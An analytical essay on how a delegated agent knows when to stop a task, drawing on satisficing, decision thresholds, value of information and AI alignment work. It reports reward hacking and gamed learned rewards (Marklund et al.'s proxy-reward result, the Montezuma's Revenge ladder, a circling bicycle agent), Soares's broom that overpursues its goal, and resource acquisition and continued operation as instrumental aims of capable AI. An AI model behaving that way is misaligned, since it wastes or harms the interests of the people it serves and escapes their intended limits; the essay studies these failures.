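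Todd and Miller showed in 1999 that other goals call for a shorter search. Suppose an interviewer has 100 applicants, whose quality is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and wants the person she hires to be as good as possible on average. She should then reject only the first 9. The average quality of her choice is about 0.9, compared with 0.8 if she rejects the first 37, although her chance of getting the very best applicant drops from 37 percent to 22 percent. An assistant told to "find us a good candidate" wouldn't know which rule to follow. An Olympic team choosing a captain may need the very best applicant, but most employers would be happier with the rule that rejects only the first 9.

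Simon thought people seldom have enough information for calculations like these. He pointed out that a person who satisfices doesn't need to estimate how much time and effort it would take to gather more. Someone who tried to calculate the ideal length of a search would also have to decide how long to spend on the calculation, and then how long to spend on that decision. At some point, they would have to stop without having proved that it was the right time.

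Artinger and colleagues divide the research by whether an optimum can be found. When people know the possible outcomes and their probabilities, there is an optimum, and satisficing can at best match it. When people can't list everything that might happen, or when a problem is too large for any computer to solve exactly, there is no known optimum for satisficing to approximate. Researchers can then only test rules against one another, and simple satisficing rules often do as well as complicated ones or better.

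Whichever side of this disagreement is right, an agent working on a manager's behalf needs a way to judge how good a result is for her. If satisficing is optimising with search costs, the agent needs to know what a better result would be worth to her. If it is a separate kind of rationality, the agent needs to know which rules have served her well, which requires some measure of success. Artinger and colleagues suggest measures such as profit or the accuracy of predictions, which can favour different rules. Simon says that we usually need a broader criterion that covers both ways of deciding before we can call one more rational than the other.

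### Turning down something better

The philosopher Michael Slote defended a more radical form of satisficing, notably in his book *Beyond Optimizing* (1989). He argued that it can be rational to turn down a better option even when taking it has no added downside. In one of his examples, a person who has had lunch and feels fine declines a free snack that he would have enjoyed. In another, the hero of a fairy tale has one wish and asks only that he and his family be comfortably off. In Slote's view, they can rationally decline more simply because they have enough, rather than to save effort or avoid later harm.

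Simon considers the objection that a rational seller would prefer 25,000 dollars for his house to 16,000, even if both are very satisfactory. He answers that the seller may not have both offers at the same time, and that the extra money may matter so little that a two-point scale (satisfactory or unsatisfactory) is a fair approximation. In his appendix, a seller who gets several acceptable offers on the same day takes the highest. Artinger and colleagues note that Simon later thought "best so far" summarized satisficing better than "good enough". In the experiments they review, people usually stop before they have looked at every option but choose the best of those they have seen.

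David Schmidtz and Michael Byron replied to Slote that settling for less needs a reason from some wider goal. Schmidtz argues that satisficing in one part of life makes sense because of the other parts. Someone who stops at an adequate house has more time for her work and her children. She can stop looking because the house is adequate, but that doesn't give her a reason to prefer it to a better house available on the same terms. Byron argues that a person who knowingly takes the worse option is irrational by his own standards unless doing so serves some further aim. If the man declines the snack because he values moderation, declining is his best choice given what he values.

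Slote's defenders can object that if a critic may add a goal such as moderation whenever someone turns down something good, no choice could ever count as a failure to optimise, and the claim that rational people optimise would have little content. This objection is reasonable when the critic is explaining other people's behaviour after the event. It is weaker when the goal is already known, as when a manager knows why she wants a list.

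If Slote is right, an agent might stop at a good enough result without further justification. But it would still have to know what is good enough for the manager, since she is the one who has to be content. The hero of the fairy tale can ask for a comfortable life because he knows what his family needs, while a stranger making the wish for him would have to guess.

If Schmidtz and Byron are right, the agent also needs a reason to settle, and that reason comes from the parent task. The agent may have reasons of its own, such as other work waiting, but it can't weigh them against a result whose value it doesn't know. If it already has quotes of 118 and 112 dollars for the same part on the same terms, it should recommend the lower one, whatever the purpose of the task. It needs to know what the manager would gain only when it considers looking for a third quote. Some AI researchers have proposed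 systems that satisfice by design, as a precaution against pursuing a goal too far, and these systems would also need a source for their thresholds.

### How sure is sure enough

Thresholds can apply to certainty as well as quality. When an agent finds a firm that claims on its website to make P, it can add the firm to the list at once, or it can check a trade register, call the factory or ask for a sample. Each check makes the claim more or less likely, but none makes it certain.

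In *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), the philosopher Richard Rudner argues that scientists face this problem whenever they accept a hypothesis. Since no evidence verifies a hypothesis completely, they have to decide that the evidence is strong enough, and this depends on "how serious a mistake would be". For example, he says we would want to be much surer that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. He also asks how certain the Manhattan Project scientists wanted to be, before setting off the first atomic bomb, that it would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and why they thought that level was high enough.

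A little algebra makes the argument exact. Let *p* be the probability that a claim is true. If the manager acts on the claim and it is false, she loses *H*, the harm from the mistake. If she doesn't act on it and it is true, she loses *B*, the benefit she could have had. Her expected loss is (1 − *p*)*H* if she acts and *pB* if she does not. Acting is better when

$$(1-p)H < pB, \qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad p > \frac{H}{H+B}$$

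This is a special case of the rule that one should choose the action with the highest expected value. Jeffrey's reply to Rudner, *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956), illustrates the rule with someone who wants to skate on a frozen lake and thinks the ice is four times as likely to hold as to break, a probability of 0.8. If a soaking is as bad as an afternoon's skating is good, the threshold is 0.5 and he should try the ice. If a soaking is ten times as bad, the threshold is about 0.91 and he should stay on the shore, even though his estimate that the ice will hold hasn't changed.

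The claim "this firm makes P" works the same way. Suppose the manager wants to send a brochure to everyone who makes the part. Writing to a firm that doesn't make P is about as bad as leaving out a firm that does, so *H* = *B* = 1 and the threshold is 0.5. Now suppose P goes into a medical device and this firm would be her only source. If wrongly relying on the firm would be 99 times as bad as wrongly passing it over, then *H* = 99, *B* = 1 and the threshold is 0.99. An agent that is 90 percent sure the firm makes P should put it on the mailing list but should not recommend it as the sole source of the medical part.

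Higher stakes can lower the threshold. In a recall, the manager has to decide whether to call a firm to warn it. If missing a supplier is 999 times as bad as making an unnecessary call, the threshold is 0.001, so even a faint suspicion that the firm handles P is reason to call. An agent that tried to be careful by listing only firms it was sure about would do more harm than one that also listed firms it merely suspected.

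The manager may also care about the list as a whole. If the agent is 99 percent sure of each of 100 names, and its errors are independent, the chance that every name is right is only about 37 percent. That is fine if she plans to phone the firms one by one, because she will discover any mistake when she calls. If she plans to publish the list as an official register, and one wrong entry would lead to a lawsuit, the agent would need to be about 99.99 percent sure of each name to be 99 percent sure of the whole list.

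Rudner makes his argument partly in terms of significance levels, the standards statisticians use to accept or reject a hypothesis. The usual levels are 5 percent, 1 percent and 0.3 percent, and he quotes a textbook's remark that there is "nothing sacred" about them. A significance level limits how often a test rejects a true hypothesis, which is different from the probability *p* in the formula. But both are conventions unless someone relates them to the consequences of being wrong, and an investigator who always uses 5 percent has a stopping rule that ignores what the result is for.

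### Leaving the decision to the user

Jeffrey agreed that acceptance depends on how serious an error would be, and concluded that scientists shouldn't accept hypotheses at all. His example is a batch of polio vaccine. The scientist can't tell from the hypothesis "This vaccine is free from active polio virus" what the vaccine is for. A doctor may want to inoculate children with it, and a vet, pet monkeys. The same probability could be high enough for the monkeys and too low for the children, so whatever the scientist decides will be wrong for somebody. Always applying the strictest standard would be wrong for every user with less at stake. Jeffrey proposed that the scientist report the probability and let the doctor and the vet each decide.

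This policy is appealing for agents whose instructions don't state a purpose. A subagent that hasn't been told why the orchestrator needs information about a firm could answer "90 percent likely to make P" instead of "yes". The orchestrator, which has that information, could then apply the right threshold for the mailing list or the medical device. Jeffrey also allows the scientist to make a separate decision for each use, but the scientist would have to know the uses to do that.

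Rudner had anticipated the reply. He wrote that a scientist who determines that a hypothesis has probability *p* is accepting another hypothesis, that its probability is *p*, and so has only moved the value judgment to this second hypothesis. Jeffrey answered that it is not a scientist's job to accept hypotheses, including those about probabilities. He admitted that his view had serious difficulties, including the lack of a satisfactory theory of how evidence determines a probability. His view also fits poorly with how scientists write, since physics textbooks list Maxwell's equations as laws without attaching a degree of confirmation.

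Part of Rudner's point still holds for an agent that accepts nothing and only reports probabilities, because the agent has to decide how carefully to estimate them, and the right amount of care depends on the use. An estimate of "somewhere between 0.7 and 0.95" is precise enough for the manager's mailing list, because the whole range is above 0.5. For the medical part, she may need to know whether the probability is 0.985 or 0.995, and finding out could take weeks of testing.

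The philosopher Isaac Levi rejected both positions. In *On the Seriousness of Mistakes* (1962), he calls the view he opposed "behavioral", meaning that it reduces accepting a claim to acting on it in pursuit of some objective. In a 1960 paper, discussed in Audi's *On the Moral Neutrality of Scientific Acceptance* (1982), Levi argued that a person can accept a hypothesis without having any practical objective. In his view, scientists do need some minimum probability for acceptance, but it doesn't have to reflect their own values or those of the people they serve. Once they have committed themselves to the rules of scientific inference, they need no further value judgments.

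Audi largely agrees, and distinguishes whether a hypothesis is scientifically acceptable from whether it is reasonable to act on it. A scientist may accept that a drug is not toxic, intend to test it further, and still refuse to support its general use. This distinction is sensible for research with no particular application. It also suits an agent compiling a reference work for unknown readers, who need to know that every entry has met the same standard.

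But a fixed standard like this doesn't tell an agent when to stop working on a particular manager's question. If the agent accepts claims at 0.95, it does unnecessary checking for the mailing list and too little for the medical part. Levi can fairly reply that he was describing what scientists should believe, not what anyone should do. However, someone who delegates a search usually intends to act on the result, so Audi's second question is the one that matters to her.

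Leaving the decision to the user is also difficult in practice, because reports often have no room for a probability. If the orchestrator's form has one box for "supplier" and another for "not a supplier", an agent that is 90 percent sure has to choose one, and it can't choose well without knowing how much worse one mistake would be than the other. In *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, the philosopher Katie Steele makes a related argument about scientists who advise governments. She concedes that critics rightly faulted Rudner's reasoning, but she revives his conclusion for advisers, partly by reconsidering the form in which they must communicate their results. The problem is less serious for software, because a developer can add a probability field to the form.

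### When to report

If the form has such a field and the agent can estimate probabilities well, Jeffrey's policy removes the need for an acceptance threshold. The agent still has to decide how much evidence to gather before it reports. Jeffrey defines the scientist's task as assigning probabilities on the "currently available evidence", which depends on how long the scientist has been looking. The agent might report 0.6 after a minute on the firm's website, 0.9 after an hour, and 0.999 after a visit to the factory, and each report would be correct on the evidence it had at the time.

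The formula for the value of information gives an answer if we know *H* and *B*. Without further evidence, the manager will choose whichever action has the smaller expected loss. A check that settled the question for certain would save her that loss, so it is worth at most

$$\min\{(1-p)H,\; pB\}$$

In the table, the agent is 90 percent sure that the firm makes P, and the losses are in dollars.

| What the manager will do with the answer | *H* | *B* | Threshold | Best action at 0.9 | Most that a conclusive check is worth |
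|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send the firm a brochure | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | Send it | 0.10 |
| Use the firm as sole source of a medical part | 99,000 | 1,000 | 0.99 | Don't use it | 900 |
| Warn the firm about a recall | 1 | 999 | 0.001 | Warn it | 0.10 |

For the medical part, a factory visit costing several hundred dollars could be worthwhile. For the brochure, even a phone call probably isn't. A lot is at stake in the recall, but checking this firm further is pointless because the manager will warn it anyway. The agent should instead look for firms it hasn't thought of yet.

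An agent that knows only the threshold can't work out whether another check is worthwhile, because the threshold depends on the ratio of *H* to *B*, while the value of a check depends on their size. If the manager stood to lose 100,000 dollars from either mistake, the threshold would be 0.5, as it is for the brochure, but at 90 percent certainty a conclusive check would be worth up to 10,000 dollars instead of ten cents. An agent told "more likely than not is fine" would know when to accept the claim in both cases, but not how much checking to do.

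Jeffrey's policy can be extended so that the agent reports early and lets the manager decide whether to ask for more, just as she decides whether to act. The agent would have to report more than a probability, because 0.5 may mean either that it hasn't looked yet or that it has read everything and the evidence is evenly balanced. Another hour's work is much more likely to change the answer in the first case. If the agent also reports how much work the next check would take and how far it might move the probability, the manager can weigh that work against what she has at stake without having to explain her purpose.

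This arrangement requires her to read and answer each interim report. That is reasonable for a factory visit but makes no sense for a mailing list of 500 firms, where answering one question takes more time than preventing the mistake justifies. If she has gone home for the weekend, or is herself a program that needs one final answer before it can continue, the agent must decide alone whether to send the 0.9 now or telephone the factory first.

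## What happens when a subgoal is pursued as an end

An agent that has to decide alone when to stop may treat the instruction as a goal in itself and collect as much certainty, or as many names, as it can. Aristotle describes this kind of pursuit in the *Politics*, where he writes that medicine pursues health "in an unlimited way", as every art pursues its own end. The end limits how far an art pursues its means.

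Baker (2020), in *Aristotle on the Nature and Politics of Medicine*, uses medicine to illustrate how a goal limits the work done for it. A doctor gives drugs only as far as they promote health. Slimming, an example from the *Metaphysics*, has to stop once the patient is slim, because a doctor who continues the same treatment is then emaciating her. But a doctor can't learn from medicine how much health is enough. If a public doctor urged his patients not to become soldiers because soldiering is bad for their health, the advice would be medically sound, but Baker thinks the city's rulers would still have grounds to restrain him because they aim at a higher good than health.

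In the supplier example, the agent makes phone calls as a means of building the list, which it treats as an end. It has a reason to end each call once the firm confirms that it makes part P, but no similar reason to stop adding firms. The manager wants the list for a further purpose, so the list only needs to be long enough to serve that purpose.

People can also lose the limit on goals they set themselves. Aristotle, in *The Complete Aristotle*, describes people who want bodily pleasures, see that these seem to depend on property, and become absorbed in getting wealth. Yudkowsky calls this kind of replacement a "subgoal stomp", though the more standard name is "goal displacement". *Subgoal Stomp*, a wiki entry on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI, distinguishes two forms. In one, an agent starts with the right goal and a subgoal takes its place, as when someone who wanted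 money for a better life becomes a workaholic. In the other, the designer gives the agent the subgoal as its goal from the start, as when a software manager who wants better software pays a bonus for every bug her staff find and fix, then discovers that they are creating easy bugs. A bare instruction resembles the second form, because nobody has told the agent about a parent task.

### The cauldron

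A list of suppliers can nearly always be longer, but some instructions seem to have a natural stopping point. In the Disney film *Fantasia*, Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron, and the broom keeps bringing water until the workshop floods. In *Ensuring Smarter-than-human Intelligence Has a Positive Outcome*, Soares (2017) imagines that the broom runs a program that maximises its expected score, which is 1 if the cauldron is full and 0 if it is empty. A second cauldronful adds nothing to the score, so one might expect the broom to stop once the cauldron is full.

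Soares gives two reasons why it would not. The first is that the score leaves out most of what Mickey cares about. Yudkowsky's slides on the same example, *AI Alignment*, show part of a human's score for comparison. That score subtracts 10 if the workshop floods and 1,000 if someone gets killed, adds 0.2 if the result is funny, and includes "a whole lot more".

The second reason the broom keeps adding water is uncertainty. Arbital's *Task (AI goal)*, an encyclopedia entry, supposes that the cauldron only has to be 90 percent full by one o'clock. The broom's cameras or memory may be faulty, so the probability that the cauldron is full enough never reaches exactly 1, and another bucket always raises it slightly. Soares adds that there might be a leak. If the probability is 99.9 percent and the broom has time and water left, a plan that raises it to 99.99 percent has a higher expected score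 than stopping.

The 90 percent threshold sets how much water is enough, but it doesn't limit how much effort the broom spends making sure there is that much. Simon's house seller also has a two-point scale, but he stops at the first offer that reaches the upper point, while the broom keeps working to maximise its chance of having reached it.

A penalty for effort would stop the broom. Raising the probability that the cauldron is full from 99.9 to 99.99 percent is an increase of 0.0009. If a full cauldron is worth 10 dollars to Mickey, that increase is worth less than a cent, and he wouldn't want the broom to spend two cents' worth of effort on it. If he needs the water for fighting fires, and an empty cauldron would cost him 100,000 dollars, the same increase is worth 90 dollars. A programmer could therefore make the broom stop at the right time by penalizing it for each bucket, but would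 first have to find out what the water is for.

### Limits on trying

Some researchers have looked for ways to limit effort without working out how heavily to penalize it. Arbital defines a *task* as a goal that an agent can satisfy as fully as possible by working on a bounded part of space, for a limited time, with limited effort. "Make it as probable as possible that the cauldron is full" is not a task, because more effort always helps. "Carry out a plan with at least a 95 percent chance of filling the cauldron to 90 percent" is one, because all plans that reach 95 percent count as equally good. However, a plan that floods the workshop may also reach 95 percent, so the rule allows the broom to stop but doesn't require it to.

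Arbital's *Mild optimization* gives the example of an AI asked to paint one car pink. The AI should paint one car and stop, without going to extremes to become slightly surer that the car is pink. The entry calls this behaviour *mild optimisation* but doesn't claim to offer a way to guarantee it. One difficulty is that an agent that accepts any plan that scores above 95 percent may accept a plan to build a second agent that maximises, particularly if that is the easiest way to get the job done.

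The entry describes Jessica Taylor's *quantilizer* as some progress. Roughly, a quantilizer takes the things that might ordinarily happen, ranks them by score, and picks one at random from, say, the top 1 percent. This makes any possibility at most 100 times as likely as before. If one in a million ordinary ways of filling a cauldron floods the workshop, the chance that a quantilizer floods it is at most 1 in 10,000.

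That helps protect against disasters that nobody thought to include in the score, but it doesn't determine when to stop. Suppose a quantilizer has to list the suppliers of P, and its score is the number of correct names. The top 1 percent of ordinary searches are the ones that find the most firms, so a manager who needed one name will get many more. In the recall, if only one ordinary search in 100,000 finds all twenty suppliers, the quantilizer will find them all at most once in 1,000 attempts. Arbital acknowledges a weakness of this kind: a quantilizer may fall short when good outcomes are already very improbable. Someone who knew the purpose could choose a different score or percentage for each search, but the quantilizer takes both as given.

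Mickey could also tell the broom that he wants the water for washing the floor, but it would keep pouring if it still got its score for a full cauldron. As Soares points out in a footnote, a system can learn a lot about what people mean, and use it to predict what they will do, without any change in the objective it maximises.

Suppose instead that the broom's score is based on the purpose, so that it gets 1 for a clean floor. It now has a reason to stop filling the cauldron once there is enough water for the mop. But scrubbing again can always make it slightly more probable that the floor is clean. This fits Aristotle's account, since the goal of a clean floor limits only how much water the broom fetches, not how much it cleans. Knowing the purpose prevents waste on the subgoal, which may be most of the waste, but a program that maximises its score without accounting for the effort and resources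 it uses will overdo whatever goal it has.

Mild optimisation, a general tendency not to overdo things, can't replace a rationale either. It keeps an agent that has to list suppliers from taking over a telephone company to be surer of its list, but the agent still doesn't know how many names are enough. An agent that wants to help the manager and weighs its own effort against the benefit can use a rationale straight away.

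### Rewarding the intermediate step

The broom treats its subgoal as the only thing that matters. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) shows that an agent can go just as wrong when its goal is nearly right but it gives a subgoal a little value of its own. The paper studies reinforcement learning, in which a program learns to collect as much numerical reward as it can. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each situation.

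Their example has three states (the common state, the instrumental goal and the terminal goal) and two actions, "move" and "stay". In the common state, moving takes the agent to the instrumental goal with a small probability ε, and otherwise leaves it where it is. From the instrumental goal, moving always takes it to the terminal goal, and from there it always returns to the common state. The agent can also stay in the common state or at the instrumental goal indefinitely. The reward is 0 for each step in the common state, −1 for each step at the instrumental goal, and a large value *M* for reaching the terminal goal.

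For example, a purchasing agent might wait a long time for an order, spend a day comparing quotes, sign a contract that saves the company a lot of money, and go back to waiting. Comparing quotes takes effort and is worth doing only because it leads to the contract.

Take *M* = 200 and ε = 0.01. An agent that always moves spends an average of 100 steps in the common state, one at the instrumental goal and one at the terminal goal. It earns 200 − 1 = 199 every 102 steps, or about 1.95 per step. Marklund and colleagues give the general formula for this best possible average:

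$$r_* = \frac{\varepsilon(M-1)}{1+2\varepsilon}$$

The worst possible average is −1, which the agent gets by going to the instrumental goal and staying there.

Suppose the designer gives the agent a proxy, a slightly wrong reward in which the instrumental goal earns *M*/20, or 10, instead of −1. Under the proxy, an agent that keeps moving collects 210 every 102 steps, or about 2.06 per step, while an agent that stays at the instrumental goal collects 10 per step. The best policy under the proxy is therefore to stay there for ever, like a purchasing agent that compares quotes every day and never signs a contract. The true average reward per step then falls from 1.95 to −1.

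The terminal goal still earns twenty times as much as the instrumental goal, but the agent can collect the smaller reward at every step, while collecting the larger one means another long wait. With these numbers, a proxy reward just above 1.98 or so, less than 1 percent of *M*, is enough to keep the agent at the instrumental goal.

### Confusing reward with value

An error like this can easily arise because the instrumental goal is a good state to be in. The *value* of a state, *V*\*, is the best policy's expected total reward from that state onwards, minus what it would earn at its long-run average rate. Starting at the instrumental goal saves the agent an average wait of 100 steps, each worth 1.95, so the goal's value is about 195 higher than the common state's. The table gives the figures for *M* = 200 and ε = 0.01.

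| State | True reward | Value, relative to the common state | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common state | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Instrumental goal | −1 | about 195.1 | 10 |
| Terminal goal | 200 | about 198.0 | 200 |

The instrumental goal has nearly the same value as the terminal goal, but only because of what it leads to. Rewarding the agent for both therefore counts the same benefit twice. LessWrong's entry on instrumental and terminal values warns that adding up all the instrumental values in a chain of events is not meaningful.

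Marklund and colleagues say that a proxy reward *r̂* *conflates* the true reward *r* with value if

$$c\,\hat r + k = (1-\beta)\,r + \beta V_*$$

for some positive number *c*, some number *k*, and some β above 0 and no greater than 1. The numbers *c* and *k* only change the scale and the zero point, which makes no difference to which policy is best. The important number is β, the degree of conflation. If β is close to 0, the proxy is almost the true reward, and if β is 1, the proxy is simply the value.

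The proxy in the table has a β of about 0.056. For these values of *M* and ε, the agent stays at the instrumental goal whenever β exceeds about 0.015. The paper's main theorem generalises this. For any minimum degree of conflation, however small, a large enough *M* and a small enough ε guarantee that every policy that maximises the average proxy reward has a true average reward of −1. This means the agent goes to the instrumental goal and never leaves.

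A wrong reward can also be learned from people's judgements. In a common method, people compare pairs of short clips of an agent's behaviour, and a program infers a reward function that would explain their choices. The method assumes that people prefer the clip in which the agent collects more reward. But someone watching a purchasing agent may prefer a clip that ends with the agent having good quotes, because a contract is likely to follow. Marklund and colleagues prove that if people judge by value in this way, and each comparison is between two single steps from the same state, the reward function the method learns is actually the value function, up to a constant. The proof assumes unlimited data and enough comparisons to link all the states. In the example above, staying would then appear to be worth 195 per step and moving on less than 4.

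In 2018, Ibarz and colleagues trained agents on Atari games with learned reward functions. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player must use a ladder to reach a key needed to complete the level. The trained agent climbed to the top rung and stayed there. In an older case that Marklund and colleagues mention, the designers wrote the reward themselves. They rewarded a program steering a bicycle for moving closer to its destination, and it learned to ride around the destination indefinitely.

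The paper names two conditions that make an agent sensitive to this error:

- Some states offer a high reward, but the agent can't visit them often.
- Other states have a high value and the agent can visit them often, but they earn a reward well below average.

The ladder meets both conditions. The agent can complete the level only once, because that ends the game, but it can stand on the top rung indefinitely. Marklund and colleagues also imagine an AI therapist treating patients with obsessive compulsive disorder. Early in the treatment, the AI has the patient resist a compulsion for about a minute. If the AI gets a reward for each success, it gets no more rewards once the patient is cured, so it may keep setting one-minute exercises and never move on to longer ones.

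The theorem covers only the three-state example, and Marklund and colleagues leave a more general one to future work. They also expect their definition of conflation to be too strict for real settings, where a learned reward is unlikely to be an exact mixture of reward and value. The example depends on the agent collecting the intermediate reward repeatedly. If the purchasing agent got its reward of 10 only once per order, it would gain nothing by continuing to compare quotes. The result is most relevant to delegated work when someone rewards an agent for each further hour of searching or each additional name, rather than once for handing over the list.

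Van Roy (2025), in *Reward Learning*, describes a possible remedy that he and Marklund proposed. The program assumes that people judge a clip by the reward in it plus the value of the state where it ends, and it learns the reward and the value separately. This is promising because it addresses the source of the confusion. But Marklund and colleagues warn that perfect separation may be too difficult, and they prove that in some environments a small remaining error is enough to keep the agent at the wrong state.

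### Subgoals that remain subgoals

An agent that knows it is working on a subgoal can behave quite differently from one that treats the subgoal as an end. John Wentworth and David Lorell argued for this in a January 2025 essay, *Instrumental Goals Are A Different And Friendlier Kind Of Thing Than Terminal Goals*. They imagine someone who wants to bake a chocolate cake and cares about nothing else. He wouldn't mind if the oven melted ten minutes after the cake was done. But he has no cocoa powder, and while he is getting some, a melted oven, broken eggs or spilled milk would be a serious problem. So the errand comes with implicit constraints against getting the cocoa in a way that makes the other steps much harder.

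In the second example, a chef cares only about the long-term success of a restaurant, and a customer orders a chocolate cake, so the cake is now a subgoal too. The chef doesn't know what tomorrow's customers will order, but he avoids wasting ingredients or ruining tools because he may need them for other dishes.

This explains well why people who understand an errand seldom do it destructively. It also helps explain when they stop, because the other steps need time too. If the guests arrive at six and the cake takes two hours, the baker can't spend all afternoon looking for the best cocoa in town. An agent that knows only "get cocoa" has no such limit, so it can return at seven with excellent cocoa and believe that the errand went well.

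However, the constraints protect only what the parent task needs. Once the cake is out, the baker has no reason to protect his oven, and he never had a reason to protect his neighbour's. Instrumental goals can also be far-reaching. Soares argues that acquiring resources and continuing to operate would help with most objectives a very capable AI might have. A chef who cared only about his restaurant might buy up all the cocoa in town to keep it from his competitors. This wouldn't hinder any of his subgoals and might help several.

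The constraints apply only if the agent knows that its instruction serves a parent task and has some idea of what else that task requires. Suppose the manager wants the list of suppliers because her company is quietly planning to buy one of them. If the agent telephones every firm and explains who is asking, it may get a complete list but ruin the purchase. If she is preparing a recall, the same calls do no harm and may give the firms an early warning. The agent can't tell from "list the firms that supply part P" whether calling would help or do harm.

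Like the chef, the agent can take some general precautions knowing only that the manager runs a business and will have other work tomorrow. It can avoid annoying the suppliers, spending money she may need, or making commitments on her behalf. If it also knows when she needs the list, it can leave time for whatever comes next. But none of these precautions determines how many names to look for.

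## Does a bare instruction leave the stopping point open?

An agent can be careful with the manager's money and reputation and still not know how many names she needs. The argument that this is the fault of the bare instruction, and that a rationale would fix it, has five steps:

1. Effort on a subgoal is worth spending only while it adds more to the parent task than it costs.
2. One instruction can serve purposes with different stopping points.
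3. A bare instruction does not show which purpose it serves.
4. So an agent that has only the instruction cannot tell where to stop, except by luck.
5. The rationale lets it tell.

The first three steps are premises, the fourth is supposed to follow from them, and the fifth is the remedy. Most of the steps need some correction.

### Who decides how much effort is worthwhile

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz thought that someone who follows an authority gives up weighing whether the task deserves their time. On that view, an agent following its manager wouldn't keep asking this about the manager's project, though the first premise can sound like permission to do so. In *The Problem of Authority*, Raz asks what could justify "subjecting one's will to that of another" and defends an answer he called the service conception. Roughly, people should follow an authority when they will act on their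 own reasons better by obeying it than by judging each case themselves. For example, a patient whose doctor prescribes six months of drugs for tuberculosis shouldn't stop in the third month because he has thought it over and feels well.

Hatzistavrou, in *The deliberative and epistemic dimension of legitimate authoritative directives*, says that on Raz's view the patient has an ordinary reason to do what the doctor ordered and also a reason not to be moved by at least some of the considerations against it, such as the nuisance of taking pills when he feels well. If the manager's instruction works like this, the agent should make the list and let her weigh the pros and cons.

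Raz also held that people must be able to tell what an authority has decided without going back to the reasons it was supposed to weigh for them. Leiter Reports (2007), a philosophy blog, gives his example of an arbitrator who tells the two sides only that he has made the correct decision. This doesn't help them, because they would have to settle the dispute themselves to find out what he decided. By the same standard, the instruction "list the firms" seems flawed if the agent has to ask about the recall to learn what it requires.

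But the first premise is about when effort is worthwhile, not about who should judge it. The manager can decide this herself and tell the agent to spend two days on the list. The agent should then stop after two days, even if it thinks a third would be worthwhile. If she says only "list the firms that supply part P", she has decided that the agent should make a list, so it shouldn't work instead on something it considers more useful. But she hasn't decided how long it should continue, so the agent has no judgement of hers to defer to on that point. The patient would have the same problem if the doctor had given him a large bottle of pills and told him to take one a day without saying for how long.

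The arbitrator example actually supports the argument. By Raz's test, "search thoroughly" and "find enough firms" settle very little, though they sound like decisions about how far to go. The agent can find out what they require only by going back to the manager's reasons for wanting the list.

A follower of Raz could answer that the literal words settle when to stop, since "the firms that supply part P" means all of them. On that reading, a manager who only wants to know whether a second supplier exists has ordered several weeks of work. Even then, the agent must decide how sure to be that no firm is missing. Raz's theory also fits delegated work imperfectly, because it concerns reasons that the person being instructed already has, such as the patient's interest in getting well, while the reasons for the list are the manager's.

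### Switching off the light

Some instructions seem to have only one stopping point, whatever their purpose. Someone told to switch off the light presses the switch, sees the room go dark, and stops.

If someone asks for the light to be turned off so that a child can sleep, a dark room is enough. It isn't enough if an electrician is about to touch the wires in the ceiling, because the bulb may have blown at that moment or somebody may press the switch again. She wants a helper to cut the power at the fuse box, lock the box, and test the wires with a meter. The purpose also determines how long to keep trying if the switch is broken. A parent might give up and carry the child to another room, but someone hiding from an air raid would smash the bulb.

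So the second premise holds even here, but it often doesn't matter. Most people who want a light off would be happy with a glance at the bulb, and the electrician will probably say what she is doing. The premise matters more for instructions to search, check or compare.

An instruction's purpose can affect what the agent should do next as well as how much it should do. Suppose the agent is 90 percent sure that firm A makes P and 10 percent sure that firm B does, and it has time to check only one of them conclusively. If the manager needs a sole source for a medical part, and the losses are the same as in the earlier table, checking A is worth 900 dollars and checking B only 100, because A is much more likely to turn out usable. In the recall, she will warn both firms unless a check rules one out. A check can therefore save her only the one-dollar cost of an unnecessary call, so checking A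 is worth 10 cents and checking B is worth 90 cents. The agent should check A for the medical part and B for the recall.

This reversal is an instance of a theorem that the statistician David Blackwell proved in 1953. As van Rooy explains in *Questioning to resolve decision problems* (2003), if the answer to one question always settles another, the first is worth at least as much as the second in every decision problem. If neither settles the other, there is always one decision problem in which the first is worth more and another in which the second is. The theorem guarantees that such purposes are possible, not that any manager has them. But it does mean that no single ranking of everything an agent might find out is right for every purpose.

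The other half of the theorem says that finding out everything is a safe policy for an agent without a rationale when gathering information takes no effort. Bare instructions are therefore a problem only because gathering information takes effort, and the problem shrinks as less effort is needed. If a program can pull every supplier of P out of a complete database in a second, it can do so whatever the list is for, and show the manager as many names as she wants.

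### Guessing the purpose

People often work out a purpose that nobody has told them. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice*, one person says "I'm low on gas" and another replies that there is a station around the corner. The first speaker hasn't asked for anything, but the second assumes that the first wants to fill the tank, and one nearby station is enough for that.

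Grice (1975), in *Logic and Conversation*, explains exchanges like this by supposing that people in conversation cooperate. Among other things, they expect one another to give as much information as its current purposes require, and no more. He finds the same expectation outside conversation. If you are helping him mend a car and he needs four screws, he expects you to hand him four, not two or six.

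Grice wonders whether giving too much information is a failure to cooperate or merely a waste of time. He notes that it can also mislead, because the hearer may think the extra information has a point. A manager who wanted one new supplier and receives forty may suspect that the agent kept searching because of doubts about the earlier ones.

The helper can get the number of screws right because he is at the car and can see the empty holes. If he got a message in a storeroom asking for "some screws", he would have to guess or bring the whole box. Much of what looks like understanding a request may come from seeing the situation around it. Van Rooy repeats an example in which a flight attendant asks Jill, who is about to step off a plane in Helsinki, whether she knows where she is. Answering "Helsinki" shows that she does, but if a taxi driver asks her the same question as she gets out of his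 cab, that answer shows that she doesn't. Someone who read a transcript that left out the plane and the taxi couldn't tell whether her answer was good enough.

In Van Rooy's theory, the purpose of a question determines how complete the answer needs to be. In his main example, a walker asks, "Where can I buy an Italian newspaper?" She can go to the station or to the palace, and there are three possibilities: only the station sells the paper, only the palace does, or both do. Once she hears that the station sells it, she doesn't need to know about the palace, because walking to the station is a best choice either way. A complete answer would take more effort and leave her plan unchanged. But if she works for the publisher and has to collect a misprinted issue from every shop that sells it, she needs the complete answer, because it determines whether she must also walk to the palace.

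On this theory, hearers interpret a question in the way most useful to the asker, given the decision they assume she is facing. If that assumption is wrong, they can misinterpret the question. A passer-by would probably assume that the asker wants something to read, and would send the publisher's employee to the station without mentioning the palace.

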